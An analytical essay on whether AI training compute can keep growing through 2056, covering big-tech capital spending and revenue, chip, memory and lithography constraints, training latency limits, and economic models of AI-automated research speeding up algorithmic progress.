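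Few analysts expect the trend to last until 2030. Goldman Sachs projects that the four companies will spend more than \$5 trillion through the end of the decade, according to investingLive (2026). If their spending grew 1.7× a year, they would spend nearly \$14 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus that large cloud companies will spend roughly 3 per cent of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4 per cent in 2025. At a constant share of GDP, spending would grow only as fast as the economy. Three per cent would still be more than twice the peak of the telecoms boom in 2000, though less than half that of the housing boom in 2005.

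The companies are also spending almost all the cash their operations bring in. In the first nine months of 2026 they put \$496.7 billion into property and equipment, compared with \$498 billion in operating cash, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Spending had risen 93 per cent in a year and operating cash only 24 per cent. If cash kept growing 24 per cent a year and spending 70 per cent, spending would exceed operating cash by about \$400 billion in 2027 and more than \$1 trillion in 2028.

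They have begun to fill the gap with outside money. Together with Oracle, they issued \$218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise \$85 billion by selling new shares and Meta is considering \$95 billion. Shareholders are getting nervous. Alphabet lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

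### Whether revenue could justify a larger share

Spending on AI hardware could rise above 1 per cent of world output. Workers' pay is roughly half of world output, so if AI systems did a fifth of all paid work at the same rates, the revenue would be about 10 per cent of world output, and investors would be willing to fund a great deal of hardware. Competition would probably push the price of that work down, so AI would have to do considerably more than a fifth of it to bring in as much.

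Current revenue is far below that level but has grown fast. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was \$33.2 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was \$17 billion. OpenAI's was \$10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US\$10 billion* (2026). At their third-quarter rate, the two companies together were earning around \$108 billion a year, a seventh of what the four large companies were spending, although they calculate revenue differently.

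Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would raise the total by less than it seems, because much of it comes from AI developers such as Anthropic. But the cloud companies' results show strong demand. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that customers still wanted more computing capacity than the company could supply.

The boom in capital spending can pay for itself at its present pace only if revenue keeps growing much faster than 2× a year for several more years. If capital spending grew 1.7× a year and the two developers' revenue tripled every year, revenue would overtake spending in a little over three years, at about \$4 trillion a year. If revenue only doubled each year, this would take almost twelve years, and by then spending would exceed world output.

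The latest figures are mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140 per cent from the first quarter to the second but only 47 per cent from the second to the third, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss of \$567 million. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About \$50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about \$50 billion, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below plan.

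This evidence makes it plausible that AI investment will exceed 1 per cent of world output for some years. It offers little support for 10 per cent, which would require AI to replace a large part of the world's paid work, or add a similar amount, by the early or mid-2030s. Even then, the share could not keep rising, because all investment worldwide is only about a quarter of output.

### Lithography, factories, packaging and memory

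More money doesn't produce more chips straight away. A chip factory, or fab, makes circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Lithography machines project a pattern of ultraviolet light onto each wafer, and solvents then etch the pattern into its surface. The factory repeats these steps for many layers. Another plant packages the finished processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor.

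Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment needed to produce them. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the advanced chipmaking equipment, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for the leading AI chips and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Adding factory capacity has become more expensive. Epoch AI found that TSMC's capital spending grew 15 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, while the number of wafers it could process grew only 8 per cent a year. Each additional wafer of yearly capacity therefore cost about three quarters more in 2023 than in 2014. Part of the increase came from inflation and part from moving to more advanced chips. If the same relationship held, TSMC would have to raise its spending 50 per cent a year to increase its capacity by 27 per cent a year.

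The tightest constraint has moved along the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four main US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024. TSMC had already more than doubled its packaging capacity that year, from about 14,500 wafers a month to a planned 34,000, and the shortage eased in 2025.

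Memory then ran short. Newer chips use much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. The four designers used nearly the whole world supply of HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure could be as low as 54 per cent or as high as 73 per cent if the errors in the cost estimates all shift it in the same direction.

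These components cost a total of \$52 billion in 2025, which is little compared with what the large cloud companies spend, so those companies can easily afford more expensive memory. But until manufacturers finish new production lines, a higher price mostly changes who gets the memory.

The supply of processors has been less of a problem because AI chip designers can outbid the makers of phones and computers. AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could in principle get nine times as many without any new factories. But if AI's demand for wafers doubled every year and total capacity grew 10 per cent a year, AI chips would need every advanced wafer in under four years. Epoch AI expects supply to tighten soon because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to a more advanced process that phone chips also use.

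These constraints don't look severe enough to rule out a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI calculates that such a run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. It was 16 million at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.5× a year would bring it to 100 million around the end of 2027, and even growth of 1.6× a year would do so by the end of 2029. Over thirty years, manufacturers have time to build several generations of factories, so building time matters less than how much computing power each dollar spent on factories produces.

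### Whether transistors still get cheaper

According to one consultancy's estimates in the Asterisk essay, cost per transistor has risen since 2011, and by the 3-nanometre generation of 2023 it was back at about its 2005 level. Manufacturers keep their costs confidential, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

Processor dies make up only about 13 per cent of the component cost of an AI chip, so even free transistors would cut that cost by only about 13 per cent. Cheaper memory would help much more, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is difficult to make cheaply. The Asterisk essay put the most advanced HBM at \$120 a gigabyte, compared with about \$3 for ordinary memory. Stacking more layers makes HBM faster, but the layers trap heat. Hot memory loses data sooner, so it has to refresh the data more often, which produces more heat. The essay suggested that more than 12 layers might already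 be too many.

Two obstacles limit how much further transistors can shrink. The first is that light cannot print features much smaller than about half its wavelength, so manufacturers have moved to shorter and shorter wavelengths at enormous cost. X-rays have even shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons in the material and blur the pattern. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's international roadmap, predicted that lithography, the process of printing these patterns, would reach its limit around 2029. The second obstacle is heat. If the gate that switches a transistor is shorter than about 4 or 5 nanometres, random thermal motion can switch the transistor by accident. Manufacturers are further from this limit than the name "3-nanometre" suggests, because such names no longer describe gate length.

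For the 2030s, the industry mainly hopes to increase density by stacking transistors in layers. One design stacks the two types of transistor that a circuit needs, which would double their density. Two-layer processors that went on sale in 2021 gained 40 per cent. According to the essay, adding layers could bring another tenfold gain in density during the 2030s, after a projected tenfold gain by 2030. But a factory has to make every layer, so greater density does not necessarily make transistors cheaper.

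Optical switches are more speculative, as are memristors, which are components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them. The essay's guess was that they might make chips 5 to 1,000 times faster, or might never work at scale. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but the channels that carry the light are hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can hold far fewer optical switches than transistors.

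One of the essay's scenarios has Moore's law continuing until 2040 and making chips five orders of magnitude faster than in 2022. That is far too much, because doubling every two years for eighteen years gives a factor of 512, less than three orders of magnitude. Industry roadmaps usually look about fifteen years ahead, so projections for the 2040s and 2050s are almost entirely guesswork.

### The research behind Moore's law

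Sustaining Moore's law has also taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling transistor density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

One can turn this into a rough forecast. Let $A$ be the density of transistors and $S$ the number of researchers, and suppose that

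$$\text{growth rate of } A = \alpha\, S\, A^{-\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that each advance makes the next one harder. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21.5 times and the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times, so $\beta$ is roughly $4.2/21.5 \approx 0.19$. The industry has to double its number of researchers for every five doublings of density. Another thirty years of Moore's law would mean fifteen more doublings, a 33,000-fold increase in density, and would take about 7.5 times as many researchers.

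If the number of researchers grew only 3 per cent a year, in line with the economy, it would rise 2.4-fold over the thirty years. Transistor density would then increase about 1,700-fold, or an average of 1.28× a year, slightly faster than the 1.2× average assumed for price-performance after 2030 in the slower case. But the formula accounts only for the difficulty of finding new ideas. If lithography or heat stops transistors from shrinking, or if denser chips cost proportionally more, more researchers may not help.

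### Longer lead times

Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates how the lead time, from the decision to build computing capacity to its use, rises with the size of the investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under \$30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | \$30 million to \$1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | \$3 billion | 1–2 |
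| Build a very large data centre or power plant | \$10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | \$30 billion | 2 |
| Build an advanced chip factory | \$300 billion | 4–5 |

The investment is the developer's total spending on computing power, not the price of the factory. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

This slows growth because investors are unsure what larger systems will earn. Epoch AI expects them to expand in stages and wait for each stage to show a return, so longer building times delay further investment. In theory, they could pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. One economic model finds that the best policy would be to invest \$25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI considers this result dubious. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise \$7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

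In 2025 OpenAI had computing hardware worth over \$15 billion, and its value was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay the cluster until around 2035.

The five-year delay is longer than the rule of a year per tenfold increase suggests. Going from \$15 billion to \$1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, and adding a year for each moves the date only to 2032 or 2033. The delay can be longer if investors raise their spending by the same factor in every cycle while the cycles lengthen. The trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive in about 2035 or 2036 if a cycle took one year in 2025, or in about 2033 if it already took two years, as the table suggests for an investment of about \$15 billion. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the effect might be half as large as it estimates, although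 in that passage its main estimate is eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

So far, building times have not lengthened much as data centres have grown to a gigawatt. Sites with about 100,000 chips typically took 1–2 years, although xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Sites of a gigawatt or more take about two years, at most a year longer for roughly ten times the computing capacity, probably because builders can work on many buildings at once. When Epoch AI published its argument, it expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site by January 2028.

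Investors are also committing money before they see results. Anthropic has promised to spend about \$895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is thirteen times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. These contracts run for years, and a company may try to renegotiate them if its revenue falls short, but they let suppliers start building long before the money comes in.

The argument is stronger for chip factories, which have the longest delays in the table. TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take around three years to build, and permits can add several more. When demand grows faster than factories can be built, even customers willing to pay for the machines have to wait, as the memory shortage shows. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by \$5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

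Epoch AI thinks developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for one or two years despite such delays, by using more of their chips for training and fewer for experiments and customers. Developers could also apply for permits before they have the money.

Lead times affect compute in the 2030s much more than in 2056. As with a temporary pause, reaching the spending ceiling in 2035 instead of 2030 would reduce compute in 2056 only if the delay also slowed improvements in chips.

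### The latency limit on a single run

A developer with unlimited chips could still not train a model of any size in nine months, because some steps have to happen one after another. The model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Within each batch, the data passes through the layers of the network in order. The shortest possible training time is therefore

$$T = \frac{D}{B} \times n \times \tau,$$

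where $D$ is the number of tokens, $B$ the number of tokens in a batch, $n$ the number of layers and $\tau$ the minimum delay, or latency, for each layer.

Epoch AI estimates $\tau$ from Nvidia's hardware. Multiplying two matrices takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and eight closely linked chips need another 9.2 microseconds to combine their results. A typical layer has four such multiplications, and the data passes through it forwards and then backwards. This gives $8 \times 13.7 \approx 110$ microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI raises to 120.

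With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model that fits into nine months has about 700 trillion parameters. At Chinchilla's proportions it needs $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ tokens. The figures imply about 850 layers:

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{16}}{6 \times 10^{7}} \times 850 \times (1.2 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}.$$

Such a run takes about $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, the same as the slower case's run in 2056.

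A real run of this size would need far more than eight chips to work on each multiplication, and signals between servers take longer. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. But larger models can probably learn from larger batches. Allowing for this, Epoch AI puts the limit between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP.

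If training compute grew 5× a year from $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030, it would enter this range around 2032 and leave it around 2034. The slower case would enter it around 2037 and still be within it in 2056. The projection based on Nesov's argument ends at $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, six times the top of the range.

Engineers could raise the limit by reducing the delay or using fewer layers. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so the largest possible run is proportional to $(TB/\tau)^{3/2}$. Halving the delay would therefore allow a run 2.8 times as large. Meta says the communication software it wrote to train Llama 3.1 saves tens of microseconds. Connecting chips more directly or putting more of them in each server would also reduce the delay. Developers might be able to use fewer layers too, since some experiments have removed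 up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance.

Reinforcement learning could face a similar limit at a smaller scale. A model has to write an answer one token at a time before the answer can be checked. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, so a nine-month run has time for only about 24,000 such answers in sequence. The model can write many answers in parallel, but it can't be trained on them until they are finished.

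The latency limit applies only to a single training run. A developer that reached the limit could use its remaining chips to train other models, run experiments or serve customers.

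## Whether AI-driven research could offset a slowdown

In the slower case, training compute grows about 1.44× a year in the early 2030s, compared with 5× in recent years. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing 3× a year, effective compute has been growing 15×. To keep it growing that fast after 2030, efficiency would have to grow

$$15 / 1.44 \approx 10.4$$

times a year. It would double every three and a half months instead of every seven and a half. Algorithmic research would therefore have to go slightly more than twice as fast as now, at a time when slower growth in compute was making it harder. Developers can't achieve this by hiring, because by the figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* the leading companies' staff has already been growing 2–3× a year. The remaining possibility is that AI systems do the research.

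### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use finished models. In the chip technology loop, it improves the design of chips and of the machines that make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

The loops would run at very different speeds. A developer can use better software almost immediately, while a better chip design has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper has more than twenty authors, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

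### The returns parameter

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic efficiency $A$ captures this, with $E$ now standing for all research effort instead of only experimental compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

As in the formula for Moore's law, $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A larger $\lambda$ means extra researchers add more. The returns parameter, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort can sustain without progress slowing.

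If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If that extra effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency ($r > 1$), each doubling comes faster than the last, but if it produces less than one ($r < 1$), progress continues but keeps slowing.

The table shows one path of each kind. The first uses the averages that Chan and colleagues take from three fields of AI research, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The second is an invented example with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$. Both hold compute constant and start with an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, which is close to the rate of 6× a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated.

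| Doubling of efficiency | Months taken if $r = 1.39$ | Months taken if $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 107 |

On the first path, efficiency rises 512-fold in about a year and a half, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. On the second path, the same gain takes almost nine years, which is slower than the historical trend.

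The first path is probably too fast even if $r$ is right. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Other models assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both parameters leaves $r$ unchanged, but progress then takes 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of about 17.

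In the equation, efficiency can also become infinite, in this case after 19 months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to reach than economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. That time is already under three months by the third doubling in the table, but Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much this would help.

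### Published estimates

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Chan and colleagues report its central values for the three fields as between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 1.25, taken from earlier work on software such as computer vision and chess programs.

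Ho and Whitfill themselves say that work on this question has relied on flawed data and models. They measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Compute also grew very quickly over the same years. If some of the gains came from improvements that depend on scale, the estimates overstate how much research contributed, and $r$ would be lower in a slowdown. On the other hand, most estimates leave out post-training, where developers have recently made much of their progress.

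*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, at least three years of progress will fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years will. These results depend heavily on the inputs. The simulation assumes that automation immediately makes progress 2 to 32 times faster, and at the top of that range ten years of progress would fit into one without any further acceleration.

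### Whether automated researchers would run out of compute

AI systems doing research would greatly outnumber human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If the systems were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's, that daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ.

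But the AI researchers would all have to share the same chips for their experiments. This is the main argument against a software explosion, and it matters more in a slowdown, because the supply of chips would also grow slowly.

How far AI-driven research could offset a slowdown depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally at the start, and a developer multiplies its research labour by 100 without adding any compute for experiments. With $\sigma = 2$, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

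Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips in response. Their estimate of 2.58 would allow an intelligence explosion.

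They then tried a second version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grow, each experiment takes more computing power. Better algorithms don't offset this, because they make the experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor. In this version $\sigma$ came out at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

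The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The second version therefore has almost the same quantity on both sides of the equation. The ratio is also doubtful, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

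Researchers can get more from a fixed number of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, designing experiments that need less computing power, and predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already allow some of this. A slowdown could even help a little. If the latency limit stops the largest training run from growing, a full-size experiment stops needing more computing power, and the developer can use its other chips to run more such experiments.

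### Small tests and large models

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) examines whether small experiments are enough. His team at the University of Chicago's XLab surveyed the methods used in successive generations of language models, including GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek. They called an advance compute-independent if it already helped small models, and compute-dependent if it helped only large ones.

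They then tested some of these methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×. One of them, FlashAttention, does the same calculation while moving less data, so forecasters may already have counted its gain as better utilisation. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at this size, although developers of large models have found it very useful.

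Josephson puts the gains from the largest compute-dependent advances at 10–50× or more. He estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of all past gains, and nearly all the ones his team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. He concludes that an AI system with little compute would struggle to discover the next such advance.

The experiments support only part of this. The team tested one size of model and relied on other people's work for the gains at large scale. They measured loss and left out post-training. An improvement that helps mainly in large models can also be detected in small ones. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks in models of at most 29 million parameters.

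Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a similar objection. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs now come close to the largest scale. Josephson replies that small experiments have themselves grown. A test on hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company today but would have been very large a few years ago. If he is right, a long hardware slowdown would eventually slow algorithmic progress, because small experiments would stop growing too.

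DeepSeek-V3 provides some evidence for both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, whereas Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek made a strong model despite a shortage of chips. But according to Josephson, the methods that helped it most work best at scale.

Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. More efficient AI adds workers for tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. If people still had to do 10 per cent of the work in sequence with the rest, research could go at most ten times faster, however many AI researchers there were. That would still be far more than the twofold acceleration initially needed to offset the slowdown.

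### How much research AI does now

Developers have begun to publish their own measures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It notes in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make these ratings.

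OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the priorities. Such a system is far from full automation, and Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems experienced people can solve in hours or days.

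None of these figures shows how much AI speeds up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects some estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The first two are people's own impressions, and the third measures volume, which AI can increase eightfold without producing eight times as many useful results.

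AI-driven research seems to have had only a small effect on capabilities so far. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score on Epoch's index rose 17 points, or about 16 a year, compared with a trend of 14 a year since late 2024. Two models are weak evidence, and compute was also growing, but a doubling of the pace should have been visible.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

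*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether progress would now accelerate if human labour and compute stopped growing. This requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1.$$

The paper takes the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about 3× a year. It estimates from Epoch's data that doubling efficiency raises a model's index score by about 4.5 points. For the feedback loop between AI and research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. The paper roughly estimates the actual increase at 9 per cent per point, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents came into use.

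Multiplying the three terms then gives about 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration without more people and chips. The result is sensitive to every input. A return to research above about 1.7 would push the product past 1. But if research inputs have been growing much faster than 3× a year, each unit of effort has achieved less than the paper assumes, and the return could be below 1. Inputs may have grown that fast, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

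The paper also finds that capability's effect on research has been increasing lately, so the answer could change soon. Two of its authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be brief or narrow. AI is likely to improve some algorithms much more than others. If the programs that run on a chip already reach half of its maximum speed, AI can make them at most twice as fast. After that, progress would depend on the parts of training that AI improves more slowly. AI could also become excellent at optimising code without improving nearly as much at work where feedback is slow. Measured algorithmic efficiency would then rise with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

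### How far software could improve

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. It puts a human lifetime of learning at $10^{24}$ FLOP and compares this with a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with $10^{29}$ FLOP. If the model's computations were about as useful as a brain's, as Forethought assumes, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.

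AI could learn more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to build brains within tight biological constraints. For these reasons, Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to its estimate of possible efficiency gains, for a total of 9 to 15.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. That caution seems right, because the first five orders of magnitude depend on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If the brain performs $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{29}$ FLOP and this part of the gain disappears. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which helped prepare the brain to learn. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*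 uses a wider range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Forethought's starting point is close to the $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run that might be feasible in 2030, so its ceiling on efficiency gains can be compared with the slower case. If software alone had to keep effective compute growing 15× a year, 12 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would run out by about 2042. Gains of 9 orders of magnitude would last until 2039, and 15 until 2044. Staying on the old trend until 2056 would take an efficiency gain of about $10^{28}$, far above that range.

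Software could therefore make up for a hardware slowdown for roughly a decade, if research becomes and stays twice as fast. A faster explosion would bring the gains earlier but also reach the ceiling sooner. Even the earlier projection of 3× a year until 2056 would use slightly more than 12 orders of magnitude.

### Better chips and more factories

After that, growth would have to come from hardware. Considering research effort alone, chip technology looks more promising than software. A doubling of researchers has supported about five doublings of transistor density, compared with one or two doublings of AI software efficiency. AI could easily supply the researchers if it could do the work.

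Even if AI kept price-performance growing 1.4× a year until 2056, the final training run would be only 47 times larger than in the slower case, a much smaller gain than software might contribute.

The production loop could do more, because better AI raises economic output and some of the extra output pays for more chips. So far, this effect is visible mainly in AI companies' own revenue. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

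If AI and robots eventually did much better, the economy might grow 30 per cent a year from 2030 instead of 3 per cent. If spending on the largest training run kept pace, it would be about 425 times higher in 2056 than in the slower case, enough for a run of roughly $2.5 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. That run would need at least 640 GW, even with the best 4-bit chips. It would also be far above the latency limit for a single training run, so developers would have to use much of the hardware in other ways.

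Forethought's ceilings for all three loops add up to about 23 orders of magnitude of growth with energy collected on Earth. Growth of 15× a year starting in 2030 would reach that limit by about 2050.
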